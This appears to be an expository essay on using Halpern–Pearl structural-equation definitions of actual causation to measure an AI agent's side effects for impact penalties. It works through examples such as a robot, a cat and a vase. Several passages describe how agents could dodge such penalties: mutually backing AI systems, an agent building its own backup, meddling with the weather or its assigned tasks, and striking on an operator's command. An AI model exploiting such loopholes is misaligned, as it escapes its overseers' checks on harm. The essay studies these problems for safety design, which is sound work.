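# Structural-equation definitions of actual causation as measures of an AI agent's impact

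## Why an impact penalty needs a definition of causation

Actual causation is the relation between one particular event and another that it brought about, as when a stone thrown on a particular afternoon broke a particular window. It differs from general tendencies, such as smoking causing cancer. Around 2000 the computer scientist Judea Pearl, soon joined by Joseph Halpern, began to define the relation with systems of equations, and many others have since offered similar definitions. Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, name explainable AI, legal liability and scientific explanation as fields where actual causation is central. In AI safety, these definitions could provide the rule needed to penalize an agent for its side effects, by determining which changes in the world the agent caused.

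An *impact penalty* is a term that designers subtract from an agent's reward in proportion to the changes it makes in the world beyond its task. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward, and that reward usually depends on little besides the task. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples. One agent has to get from A to B quickly, and a vase stands in the shortest path. Another has to make an omelette. The designers want the first agent to walk around the vase and the second to break the eggs, without having to list everything in the building that matters. A penalty on change in general can achieve both. Walking around the vase takes only a few extra seconds, so a modest penalty is enough to protect it, while the reward for the omelette is large enough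 to outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs.

Most of this work comes from reinforcement learning. For agents built on language models, *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly examined side effects at evaluation time. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty on language-model agents that do favours for one team at the possible expense of an absent team. Among favours designed as traps, the share that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also granted fewer favours overall, 70.5% compared with 77.5% without the penalty. In that experiment the designers knew beforehand which harm to penalize, but a general impact penalty has to identify changes that nobody listed.

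### The common form of the penalty

At each time step $t$ the agent of Krakovna and colleagues takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and receives

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $s'_{t+1}$ is a *baseline* state representing how the world should otherwise have been, $d$ measures the actual state's deviation from it, and $\beta$ sets how much deviation matters. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, find these parts (baseline, deviation, scale) in most proposals. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed an early version, $U=u-\mu R$, where $u$ is the goal and $R$ the penalty. Their baseline is the world in which the AI was never turned on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine the start signal passing through an unstable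 gas with a tiny chance of blocking it.

Choosing a baseline raises the question of what the agent caused, and the obvious choices handle it badly. If the baseline is the agent's starting state, the agent is penalized for every change in the world, including changes made by others, and so has a reason to prevent them all. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated sushi restaurant in which a dish travels along a belt towards a hungry customer. With this baseline, two of their three deviation measures led the agent to take the dish off the belt, because a customer eating it would have counted as impact.

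The *inaction baseline* removes that incentive by comparing the actual world with one in which the agent did nothing from the start. The customer eats in both worlds, so the agent is not penalized for the meal. But this baseline can lead the agent to undo its own work. In another simulation, the agent earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Under several versions of the penalty, it then put the vase back to break, because the vase would have broken in the inaction world. A stepwise variant avoids this by comparing the actual world with one in which the agent skipped only its latest action. To catch delayed effects, it runs both worlds forward with the agent idle and compares them over time.

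Under every version of the inaction baseline, an agent is not penalized for an effect that would have happened without it, as Krakovna and colleagues point out. In their example, an agent is driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash, so it can spill coffee over the seats without penalty. They suggest a better null action, such as following the road, but concede that it is hard to define one without reference to the task. That change might work for the coffee, where the other cause of the mess is the agent's own inactivity, but it doesn't help when the other cause is somebody else.

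### Structural causal models and the but-for test

Stating that problem exactly takes some notation. A *structural causal model* $M$ is a set of variables with one equation for each, giving its value from the values of its direct causes:

$$X_i=f_i(\text{direct causes of }X_i).$$

The equations have a direction, so $Y=X$ means that $X$ determines $Y$ and cannot be rearranged to make $Y$ determine $X$. Background variables have no equations because the model does not explain them. Their values together form the *context* $u$. If no variable causes itself through a loop, the context determines the values of all the other variables, which can be found by solving the equations in order. The notation $(M,u)\models Y=y$ means that $Y$ has the value $y$ in model $M$ and context $u$.

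An *intervention* $X\leftarrow x'$ replaces the equation for $X$ with the fixed value $x'$, giving a new model, $M[X\leftarrow x']$. Recomputing the values in this model can change only $X$ and the variables downstream of it. For example, if we intervene to make a stone miss a window, the window stays whole, but someone still threw the stone.

With these pieces the *but-for test*, which lawyers have long used, becomes a formula. Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, states it in essentially this way. $X=x$ is a but-for cause of $Y=y$ in $(M,u)$ if and only if

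1. $(M,u)\models X=x$ and $(M,u)\models Y=y$, so both events happened;
2. for some $x'\neq x$ and some $y'\neq y$, $(M[X\leftarrow x'],u)\models Y=y'$.

Under the but-for test, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. An impact penalty with an inaction baseline applies this test to the agent's behaviour. It replaces the agent's action with doing nothing, recomputes the outcome, and penalises any difference.

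### The robot, the cat and the vase

A robot's arm swings and breaks a vase. A cat was already leaping at the same vase and would have broken it a second later. Five variables describe the scene, each 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not: $R$, the arm swings; $C$, the cat leaps; $RH$, the arm hits the vase; $CH$, the cat hits the vase; $V$, the vase breaks. The context sets $R=1$ and $C=1$. The remaining equations are

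$$RH=R,\qquad CH=C\wedge\neg RH,\qquad V=RH\vee CH.$$

In words, the arm hits the vase if it swings, the cat hits the vase if it leaps and the arm has not already hit it, and the vase breaks if either hits it. If the arm swings and the cat leaps, then $RH=1$, $CH=1\wedge\neg 1=0$, and $V=1\vee 0=1$. The arm broke the vase before the cat reached it.

Now intervene with $R\leftarrow 0$. The arm stays still, so $RH=0$, so $CH=1\wedge\neg 0=1$, so $V=0\vee 1=1$. The vase breaks anyway. $R=1$ is therefore not a but-for cause of $V=1$, and a penalty that looks at whether the vase ends up broken charges the robot nothing. Other interventions fare no better:

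| Intervention | $R$ | $C$ | $RH$ | $CH$ | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (what happened) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $R\leftarrow 0$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $C\leftarrow 0$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $RH\leftarrow 0$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $R\leftarrow 0$ and $C\leftarrow 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No single event in the model passes the but-for test, so under that test nothing caused the vase to break.

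This is *preemption*, in which one cause produces the effect and thereby stops a backup that would have produced it. The observation that the but-for test fails in such cases dates back to at least 1925, according to Hitchcock. In his example, two children, Suzy and Billy, each have a stone to throw at a window. In the first version, Billy would throw only if Suzy did not, so her throw stops the backup before it begins (early preemption). In the second, Billy's stone is already in the air when Suzy's hits the window (late preemption). The cat case is also late preemption, and the equations above are those of this second version with the variables renamed.

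Late preemption is the harder of the two. The philosopher David Lewis proposed to save the but-for test by allowing chains: $X$ causes $Z$ if $X$ is a but-for cause of some intermediate event which is in turn a but-for cause of $Z$. With the right intermediate event, this handles the stone that Billy never threw. It fails for the vase because, although the swing is a but-for cause of the arm's hitting, the $RH\leftarrow 0$ row of the table shows that the hit is not a but-for cause of the breakage. Lee and Bareinboim distinguish *dependence*, which is whether the effect would have changed had the cause been different, from *production*, which is the passing of influence through intermediate events. The robot's arm produced the breakage, though the breakage did not depend on it.

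A zero penalty is defensible for one vase, because the vase was doomed and a penalty meant to keep the world near its undisturbed course has nothing left to protect. The stepwise penalty even adds a small amount for the lost second. Suppose the comparison gives the $k$-th step the weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$, as in the version of Krakovna and colleagues, and the arm is $n$ steps ahead of the cat. The two futures then differ only for those $n$ steps, which have total weight $1-\gamma^n$. For $n=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the robot's penalty is about a hundredth of what it would be in a room without a cat.

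The zero penalty is harder to defend as a standing rule for an agent, because the exemption depends on the agent's own forecast. Suppose the robot gives the cat a 90% chance of leaping, and a leaping cat never misses. The robot's expected but-for penalty is then a tenth of the full penalty, and once the arm has struck the vase, nobody can find out whether the cat would have broken it. The exemption also grows with the number of other things that might do the same damage, so it is largest in crowded and dangerous places.

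### Two systems, each the other's backup

The problem gets worse when the backup cause is a second AI. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes such a case and credits the observation to Stuart Armstrong. Two AIs receive the same task and normally divide the work, but if either fails to perform, the other does all of it. Each estimates its impact by comparing what it does with doing nothing. If either did nothing, the other would bring about almost the same outcome, so each estimates its own impact as almost zero, even though together they may be changing a great deal.

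A small model shows why. Let $A=1$ and $B=1$ mean that the first and the second system are at work, let $T$ mean that the second takes over the first one's share, and let $H$ mean that somebody does this share:

$$T=B\wedge\neg A,\qquad H=A\vee T.$$

With $A=B=1$ the first system does its share, so $T=0$ and $H=1$. Under $A\leftarrow 0$, $T$ becomes 1 and $H$ stays 1. These are the vase equations with one step missing, but the preemption here is early because the takeover never starts. Exchanging $A$ and $B$ gives the same result for the second system's share. Any damage that comes with the task also goes unpenalized.

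An agent could also arrange this for itself. Arbital describes one that builds its own backup in a first round of work. The two systems then carry out the steps the agent would have carried out alone, so building the backup adds no apparent impact. From the next round on, neither system appears to have an impact, because the other would have produced the same outcome. The first-round penalty could include the backup's effect on later comparisons. But the agent would then be minimising impact across tasks, which, according to Arbital, gives it reasons to meddle now to reduce its later impact, for instance by stabilising the weather or influencing which tasks its programmers set.

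Armstrong and Levinstein recognize the wider danger that several low-impact AIs might together have a large impact. They propose what they call a patch, which makes each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others. Elsewhere in the paper, they use a similar method to let two AIs help deflect an asteroid with a laser that needs both an x-coordinate and a y-coordinate. Each AI calculates one coordinate and counts its impact only in worlds where the other AI is off. The laser would miss in those worlds, so each AI can answer freely, and the asteroid is deflected.

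No simple rule for treating the other system works in both cases. When either system suffices (in effect, $H=A\vee B$), the first system's contribution appears only if we imagine the second switched off. When both are necessary ($D=A\wedge B$, the laser), that contribution disappears unless we leave the second on. The answer therefore depends on what we hold fixed while testing a cause, and at what value. The Halpern–Pearl definitions are rules for making this choice, and they count the robot as a cause of the broken vase.

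### What a candidate measure has to supply

A definition that gives the right answer in the vase example still gives only a yes-or-no answer about something that has already happened. A measure based on that definition must provide more than this to be used in the penalty formula.

1. It must give a verdict for each effect separately. The robot may have broken the vase and had no part in the cat's landing on the table, and a single distance between two whole worlds does not say which differences to charge to whom.
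2. It must give a size. Krakovna and colleagues tested a penalty that asked only how hard it was to get back to the baseline, and it reached its maximum at the first irreversible change, whether the agent had broken one vase or a hundred. In a simulation where every route to the goal meant moving a box irreversibly, their agent pushed the box into a corner for good, because the gentler push cost just as much.
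3. The agent must be able to compute the value before it acts. Hitchcock notes that people typically make claims of actual causation after the fact, when they know whose stone arrived first. A robot choosing whether to swing has to work from a forecast of the context, cat included. For this reason Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, list a prediction model among the things a low-impact agent needs, beside a default world and a measure of difference.
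4. It must rank actions. An agent picks the action with the highest value of reward minus penalty, and a penalty that is equal for all actions cancels out of that comparison. Arbital describes how this could happen to a measure that counts affected variables: once the agent's model of the world is detailed enough for every action to affect everything, all actions carry the same maximum penalty, and the agent behaves as though it had none.

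## The three Halpern–Pearl definitions

The Halpern–Pearl definitions keep the but-for test but let us apply it while holding some of the other variables fixed. The held variables and their values form a *contingency*. If any contingency were allowed, the cat would count as a cause of the broken vase as easily as the robot, because if we hold the robot's arm still, the vase breaks only if the cat leaps. Each of the three definitions therefore restricts which contingencies we may use, and each does so differently.

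Halpern and Pearl (2001) published the first definition in a conference paper, *Causes and explanations*. The second is in their longer paper, *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2000), which they first posted in 2000 and revised for a journal in 2005. Halpern (2015) proposed the third on his own in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*.

### The clauses

Let $X$ be one or more variables, and let $\varphi$ be the effect, such as $V=1$. In all three versions, $X=x$ is an actual cause of $\varphi$ in $(M,u)$ if and only if it satisfies three clauses.

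- AC1: $(M,u)\models X=x$ and $(M,u)\models\varphi$, so both the cause and the effect happened.
- AC2: the effect depends on $X$ under a permitted contingency. Each version spells this out differently.
- AC3: $X$ is minimal, meaning that no smaller set of the same events satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC3 excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without it, if lighting a match caused a fire, then lighting a match and sneezing would also count as a cause.

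For AC2, the 2001 version divides all the variables that have equations into two groups, $Z$ and $W$, with $X$ in $Z$. The idea is that $Z$ contains the process by which $X$ brings about the effect, and $W$ contains whatever is off to the side. $X=x$ satisfies AC2 if, for some such division, there are values $x'$ for $X$ and $w$ for $W$ such that

$$\text{(a)}\quad (M[X\leftarrow x',\,W\leftarrow w],u)\models\neg\varphi,$$

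$$\text{(b)}\quad (M[X\leftarrow x,\,W\leftarrow w,\,Z'\leftarrow z^*],u)\models\varphi\quad\text{for every subset }Z'\text{ of }Z,$$

where $z^*$ stands for the values that the variables in $Z'$ actually had. Part (a) is the but-for test inside the contingency. The values $w$ can be anything, including values that the variables never took. Part (b) is a sufficiency condition. We return $X$ to its actual value, leave the contingency in place, and check that the effect still happens, even if we also force some of the variables in $Z$ back to their actual values. Halpern and Pearl added it to stop us from choosing a contingency that interferes with the process we are trying to uncover.

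Part (b) allows the intermediate variables to change, as long as the effect still occurs. Suppose the arm and the cat hit the vase together, and a sensor counts the hits, so $N=R+C$, with $V=1$ if $N\geq 1$. To test the robot, we hold $C$ at 0, which lowers the count from 2 to 1. The vase still breaks whether we leave $N$ at 1 or set it back to 2, so the contingency is acceptable. Halpern and Pearl use a voting machine with this structure to explain why they did not require every variable in $Z$ to keep its original value.

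The 2005 version keeps (a) and strengthens (b):

$$(M[X\leftarrow x,\,W'\leftarrow w,\,Z'\leftarrow z^*],u)\models\varphi\quad\text{for all subsets }W'\text{ of }W\text{ and }Z'\text{ of }Z.$$

Now the effect must also survive when only part of the contingency is in place and the rest of $W$ follows its own equations.

The 2015 version has no part (b). It requires only that there be some set $W$, with actual values $w^*$, and some $x'$ such that

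$$(M[X\leftarrow x',\,W\leftarrow w^*],u)\models\neg\varphi.$$

We can hold variables fixed only at their actual values. A sufficiency condition would add nothing because, as Hitchcock states in his account of the 2001 version, setting variables to the values they already have leaves every other value in the model unchanged. In all three versions, a choice of $W$, its values and $x'$ that satisfies AC2 is called a *witness*.

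| | 2001 | 2005 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values at which we may hold $W$ | any | any | actual values only |
| With $X$ at its actual value, the effect must survive | the whole contingency | every part of the contingency | no extra condition |
| Can a cause consist of several events? | no | yes | yes |

### The vase again

In the vase model, $RH=R$, $CH=C\wedge\neg RH$ and $V=RH\vee CH$. The arm swung and the cat leapt, so $RH=1$, $CH=0$ and $V=1$.

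The 2015 definition lets us hold $CH$ at 0, because the cat did not in fact hit the vase. If we then set $R\leftarrow 0$, neither the arm nor the cat hits the vase, so $V=0\vee 0=0$. The breakage depends on the swing, so $R=1$ is a cause. The same witness shows that the arm's hitting the vase, $RH=1$, is also a cause.

For the cat, we set $C\leftarrow 0$ and look for something to freeze, but nothing helps. $R$ and $RH$ are both 1 whether we freeze them or not, and the vase breaks whenever $RH=1$.

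Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions the same witness works for the robot, since it uses only actual values. We could also hold $C$ at 0 and imagine that the cat never leapt. The cat takes more work, because these definitions let us try the mirror image of that contingency and hold the arm still:

| Intervention | $R$ | $C$ | $RH$ | $CH$ | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R\leftarrow 0$, $CH\leftarrow 0$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
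| $C\leftarrow 0$, $R\leftarrow 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $C\leftarrow 1$, $R\leftarrow 0$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $C\leftarrow 1$, $R\leftarrow 0$, $CH\leftarrow 0$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the arm still, the vase breaks if the cat leaps and survives if it doesn't, so part (a) holds. But part (b) also lets us force $CH$ back to its actual value of 0, and then the vase survives even though the cat leapt, so the cat's leap does not count as a cause under this contingency. No other contingency makes it a cause either. The cat affects the vase only by hitting it, so $CH$ has to be free to vary, and part (a) requires a contingency in which the arm does not hit. Forcing $CH$ back to 0 in any such contingency leaves the vase whole. The table's first and last rows describe the same world, in which the arm is still and the cat leaps but doesn't hit the vase. This world is used both to show that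 the robot is a cause and to rule out the cat.

One could complain that the variables $RH$ and $CH$ have the answer programmed into them, since they record who hit the vase. Halpern and Pearl meet this complaint with a model that records only what happened at each moment. Cut down to two moments and applied to the vase, their equations are

$$H_1=R,\quad V_1=H_1,\quad H_2=C\wedge\neg V_1,\quad V_2=V_1\vee H_2,$$

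where $H_i$ means that something hits the intact vase at moment $i$ and $V_i$ that the vase is broken by then. Nothing hit the vase at the second moment, so we can hold $H_2$ at 0. With $R\leftarrow 0$ the vase is then intact at both moments. The robot is again a cause and the cat is not. Halpern and Pearl add that anything resulting from the breakage also counts as an effect of the first throw (here, the swing), even if it would have happened at the same time and in the same way without it. Flowers found on the floor the next morning would be an example. The stepwise penalty would charge for the lost second, but not for the flowers.

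The robot's forecast of the cat also no longer reduces its expected penalty. In the earlier example, the cat had a 90% chance of leaping, which cut the expected but-for penalty to a tenth. Under any of these definitions, the swing is a cause if the cat leaps, by the argument above, and also if the cat stays put, because the breakage then depends on the swing, so the robot expects the full penalty.

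The conclusion is the same for the two AI systems that back each other up, where $T=B\wedge\neg A$, $H=A\vee T$, and the takeover $T$ never started. If we hold $T$ at 0 and set $A\leftarrow 0$, $H$ becomes 0, so the first system caused the result of its own share of the work. For the laser that needs both coordinates, $D=A\wedge B$, each system is a but-for cause without holding any variable fixed, so one definition covers both cases.

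### The gun that nobody fired

Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a case in which the 2001 definition gives a bad answer. A prisoner dies if one man loads a second man's gun and the second man shoots, or if a third man loads and fires his own gun. Write $L$ for the loading, $S$ for the second man's shot, $K$ for the third man's, and $D$ for the death:

$$D=(L\wedge S)\vee K.$$

The first man loaded the gun, the second did not fire it, and the third man shot, so $L=1$, $S=0$, $K=1$ and $D=1$. The third man's shot is a but-for cause of the death. Loading a gun that nobody fired should not count as a cause.

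Under the 2001 definition, the first man's loading is a cause of $D=1$. We can put $S$ and $K$ in $W$ and hold them at $S=1$, $K=0$, so that the second man shoots and the third does not. If the first man doesn't load, $D=(0\wedge 1)\vee 0=0$, which satisfies part (a). If he does load, $D=(1\wedge 1)\vee 0=1$, which satisfies part (b).

The 2005 definition rules this out by requiring that the prisoner still die when only part of the contingency is imposed. If we set $K=0$ but leave $S$ at its actual value of 0, then $D=(1\wedge 0)\vee 0=0$, and the prisoner lives although the gun is loaded. Loading was enough to kill him only because we had added a shot that never happened. The problem doesn't arise under the 2015 definition, because $K$ stays at 1 and the prisoner dies whatever the first man does.

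The mistake would affect an impact penalty that used the 2001 definition. If a robot left a can of petrol in a yard, nobody touched the can, and faulty wiring burned the shed down, the robot would incur a penalty for the fire. The equation is the same, with an arsonist who stayed at home replacing the second man.

Hitchcock thinks that the 2001 definition can handle the example if we add one more variable to the model, just as we needed variables for the hits in the stone-throwing story. He does not say which variable, but $F=L\wedge S$, meaning that the second man's gun goes off, works. The death is then $D=F\vee K$, and $F$ was actually 0. When we test the loading with $S=1$ and $K=0$, part (b) lets us set $F$ back to 0, and the prisoner lives. The same step ruled out the cat. This repair depends on the modeller thinking of $F$, while the 2005 and 2015 definitions give the right answer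 without it.

### Why the 2015 version keeps to actual values

Halpern starts from how people argue about such cases. To show that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not, we point out that her stone hit it and his didn't. We don't usually bring in what would have happened if Billy had stayed at home. Halpern also had counterexamples to the 2005 version, and several of them depend on a contingency that sets a variable to a value it never actually had.

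One example concerns an election that candidate A wins by 17 votes to 2. Under the 2005 definition, the 17 voters for A are causes of the victory and the 2 voters for B are not. But if there is a third candidate, C, for whom nobody votes, the 2 voters for B also become causes. The 2005 definition lets us suppose that 8 of A's voters had switched to C, which makes the count 9 for A, 2 for B and 8 for C. If one of B's voters had also switched to C, A and C would have tied, so in this contingency A needs that voter to stay with B. The 2015 definition does not let us move the 8 voters, so B's supporters are not causes.

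Another of Halpern's cases is closer to a side effect. Company A dumps 100 kg of a pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and the fish die. Suppose it takes 80 kg to kill them. Company A is a but-for cause, since B's 60 kg alone would have been harmless. Under the 2015 definition, company B is not a cause, because A's 100 kg was enough on its own. Under the 2005 definition, B is not a cause if A's only options were 0 and 100 kg, but it is a cause if A could also have dumped 50 kg, because 50 kg would have killed the fish only with B's 60 kg added.

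That dependence is awkward for a penalty. Company B's penalty would rise or fall with an option that company A had but did not take, and a designer would have to list every amount that every other party might have dumped. But Halpern doesn't claim that the 2015 definition's answer is plainly right here. He notes that the law would typically treat B as a contributing cause, and he suggests that a measure of blame that accounts for B's uncertainty could assign B some blame.

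Because the 2015 definition only lets us freeze variables at their actual values, the model must contain a variable whose actual value reveals the causal route, and a simple model may not. In an example Halpern discusses, five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the last four agree against the first, the first one's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote to go, the other three vote to stay, and everyone goes. Halpern's intuition is that the first two voters both caused this. But if the second had voted to stay, the last four would have agreed, the first one's vote would have decided, and everyone would still have gone. Under the 2015 definition, the second voter is not a cause until we add variables for which of the three rules was in force. Under the 2005 definition, he is a cause without those variables,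 but so are the three who voted to stay.

### Two sufficient causes at once

Suppose the arm and the cat hit the vase at the same instant, and either blow would have broken it. The model is then just $V=R\vee C$ with $R=C=1$.

Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, $R=1$ and $C=1$ are each a cause. To show this for $R=1$, we hold $C$ at 0, so that the vase breaks if the robot's arm swings and survives if it doesn't. The 2015 definition allows us to hold a variable only at its actual value, which for $C$ is 1. With $C$ at 1, the vase breaks whatever the robot does, so $R=1$ alone is not a cause. Neither is $C=1$. The vase survives if we change both, but not if we change only one, so the pair $R=1\wedge C=1$ satisfies AC2 and AC3 and is the cause. Halpern calls each member *part of a cause*.

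If a heavy chest moves only when two robots push together, $V=A\wedge B$, each push is a but-for cause, and AC3 rules out the pair as a cause. Halpern counts it as an advantage that his definition distinguishes this structure from one in which either push is enough, which the earlier versions do not. He concedes that one could also count it as an advantage of the earlier versions that they make each of two sufficient events a cause, rather than only part of one.

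The distinction matters for a penalty on a single agent. If the penalty applies only to full causes, then when two robots smash a vase at the same instant, neither is penalized. The but-for test has the same gap, which was the reason for abandoning it. So a designer who adopts the 2015 definition should apply the penalty to parts of causes as well. This agrees with Halpern's remark that what we call causes in ordinary language often correspond to parts of causes in his sense. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) follows his suggestion to treat "cause" and "part of a cause" as synonyms, and finds that the 2005 and 2015 definitions then disagree on only three of the examples in Halpern's paper.

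For single events the definitions now line up in order of strictness. Halpern proves that every but-for cause is a cause under all three, and that anything that is part of a cause in the 2015 sense is a cause in the other two. Since the 2005 version only added a condition to the 2001 version, we get

$$\text{but-for}\Rightarrow\text{2015 cause}\Rightarrow\text{part of a 2015 cause}\Rightarrow\text{2005 cause}\Rightarrow\text{2001 cause}.$$

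None of these implications holds in reverse. The vase example is a counterexample to the converse of the first, the simultaneous blows to that of the second, the voters for B to that of the third, and the unfired gun to that of the last.

Penalizing parts of causes would include some events that one might prefer to leave out. In another of Halpern's examples, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee, a bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. The antidote is not a cause of the survival in the 2015 sense, because there was no poison and the definition does not let us add any. But the antidote and the absence of poison together are a cause, so the antidote is part of one. Halpern would exclude it by adding a condition on which contingencies are normal. The penalty could also ignore the size of each contribution. In the election with only two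 candidates, 8 of A's 17 voters would have had to switch to change the result, and each of the 17 is part of a cause. A penalty based only on whether someone was part of a cause would penalize each of them as much as someone who had decided the election alone.

Changing the model can also turn part of a cause into a full cause. In the case of the simultaneous blows, we can add a variable for "the cat breaks the vase alone", $Q=C\wedge\neg R$, so that $V=R\vee Q$. The vase breaks in the same circumstances in both models. But $Q$ was actually 0, and if we hold it there and set $R\leftarrow 0$, the vase survives. The robot is now a full cause, and the cat is no longer part of one. Halpern defends a change of this kind in an example about lightning and a dropped match. He says that by including such a variable, the modeller has shown an interest in whether this particular event was responsible.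 This defence makes sense for a person investigating a fire, but it suits a penalty less well. The new equations are those of the original vase story with one step missing, so whoever builds the model can decide, by adding $Q$, that the robot's arm hit the vase first.

### Hitchcock's path test

In a 2001 paper on the intransitivity of causation, Hitchcock had already proposed freezing variables at their actual values. In his test, we take a single causal path from $X$ to $Y$ and freeze every variable off the path at its actual value. Then $X=x$ is a cause of $Y=y$ if it is a but-for cause with those variables frozen.

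For the vase, the path test gives the same verdicts as the 2015 definition, by almost the same steps. The robot's path runs from $R$ through $RH$ to $V$. We freeze $C$ at 1 and $CH$ at 0, and the vase then breaks only if the arm swings. The cat's path runs through $CH$, so $RH$ stays frozen at 1 and the cat makes no difference. When the two blows land together, however, the path test counts neither event as a cause, and it can't count their conjunction as one either.

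Its main weakness is that we must freeze everything off the path. Halpern gives a counterexample that we can turn into a robot with two arms. One command, $G$, moves both arms, and either arm is enough to break the vase:

$$A_1=G,\qquad A_2=G,\qquad V=A_1\vee A_2.$$

Without the command, neither arm moves and the vase survives, so $G=1$ is a but-for cause. But when we test the path through the first arm, we have to freeze the second at 1, and the vase breaks even without the command. The path through the second arm fails for the same reason. A penalty based on this test would apply to a robot that breaks a vase with one arm but not to a robot that uses two. The 2015 definition also lets us freeze nothing, so it counts $G=1$ as a cause.

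Hitchcock also had a looser variant, in which variables off the path may change within what he called a redundancy range. Halpern accepts that it handles this counterexample, but he thinks it is somewhat closer to the original Halpern–Pearl definition and has other problems.

### The obedient gang

Halpern presented the 2015 definition as the best of the three in his book *Actual Causality* (2016). Rosenberg and Glymour (2018), in *Joseph Y. Halpern's Actual Causality*, reviewed the book and concluded that the definition fails as a general tool. Their main example is a gang leader who orders a henchman to join him in a murder. Both fire at the same time, and either shot would have killed. The henchman fires if and only if the leader does. With $G$ for the leader's shot, $N$ for the henchman's and $E$ for the enemy's death,

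$$N=G,\qquad E=G\vee N.$$

If the leader doesn't shoot, neither does the henchman, and the enemy lives, so the leader's shot is a but-for cause. If only the henchman holds back, the leader's bullet still kills the enemy. Changing both shots would save the enemy, but changing the leader's is enough, so AC3 rules out the pair as a cause. The henchman's shot is therefore neither a cause of the death nor part of one. Rosenberg and Glymour call this "a morally intolerable result", but they accept the same kind of result for machines. If one stuck component makes a second one stick, and either alone spoils the output, an engineer should replace the first.

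Making the henchman less reliable does not change the result. Suppose he obeys with probability $p$. Halpern handles probabilities by splitting the case into deterministic ones and finding the probability that we are in one where the event is a cause. When the henchman obeys, his shooting is not a cause of the death, as before. When he disobeys, he doesn't shoot, and his not shooting is not a cause either. The probability that the henchman's action caused the death is therefore zero for every value of $p$.

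According to Rosenberg and Glymour, Halpern replied by endorsing the verdict. Others have sided with the reviewers. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) treats the example as a counterexample to the 2015 definition and prefers one under which the henchman's shot is a cause.

The objection is narrower than the review suggests, because Rosenberg and Glymour set aside the 2001 and 2005 definitions. The henchman is a cause under both, because the enemy dies if and only if the henchman fires when the leader's shot is held at 0, and part (b) also holds in either form. Halpern could get the same result under the 2015 definition by adding variables for "only the leader's bullet kills", "only the henchman's bullet kills" and "both kill", as he does for the lightning and the match. With the first two held at their actual value of 0, the death depends on the henchman.

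But the example has an odd consequence for AI agents. The henchman's shot is not part of a cause only because he was following orders. If he had been going to shoot whatever the leader did, the two shots would have been independent sufficient causes, and his would have been part of a cause. A robot that does what its operator does on command is in the same position as the henchman. If the operator hits the vase with a hammer and has the robot strike at the same moment, the robot incurs no penalty, though it would if it had struck on its own initiative. The exemption requires the operator to strike too. If the operator only gives the order and one robot carries it out, the robot's blow is a but-for cause, and if two robots carry it out together, each blow is part of a cause.

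Rosenberg and Glymour's other main objection is to the normality conditions that Halpern adds to the definition later in the book. They grant that the definition without these conditions is clean and handles Suzy and Billy correctly. But the witness that shows Suzy's throw to be a cause is a world in which Billy throws at an intact bottle and misses, and by assumption Billy never misses. If we admit only witnesses that are at least as normal as what happened, Suzy's throw is no longer a cause by itself, and only the two throws together are a cause. Halpern answers that this world "does not seem so abnormal". The reviewers find this answer ad hoc, since Billy's perfect aim is what made the case hard.

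## Default states and normality

Halpern added normality to his definition because some pairs of cases have the same equations but seem to call for different verdicts, and a rule based only on the equations can't distinguish them. The unneeded antidote, which philosophers call a case of *bogus prevention*, belongs to one such pair.

### Same equations, different verdicts

The example comes from Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*. Write $P$ for the poison that the assassin decided not to use, $B$ for the antidote that the bodyguard put in the coffee anyway, and $S$ for the victim's survival:

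$$S=\neg P\vee B,\qquad P=0,\ B=1.$$

If we write $N=\neg P$ for "no poison", this becomes $S=N\vee B$ with $N=B=1$. This has the same form as the equation for the arm and the cat that hit the vase at the same instant, $V=R\vee C$ with $R=C=1$. It seems right that each blow contributed to breaking the vase, but most people would deny that the antidote contributed to the survival.

Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, the antidote is a cause because, with $P$ held at 1, the victim lives if the bodyguard adds the antidote and dies if he doesn't. Under the 2015 definition, the antidote is only part of a cause.

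A robot is in the bodyguard's position if it fits a spare filter to a water tank, no contamination ever arrives, and the water stays clean. If $K$ is contamination, $F$ the filter and $W$ clean water, then $W=\neg K\vee F$. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, the robot is a cause of the clean water. Under the 2015 definition it is part of a cause, so a designer who penalizes parts of causes, to stop two robots from avoiding the penalty by smashing a vase together, will penalize this robot too. The water would have been clean anyway, but that can't be a reason to exempt the robot, because the doomed vase would have been broken anyway too. The two cases seem to differ because tanks normally hold clean water, while vases are not normally broken.

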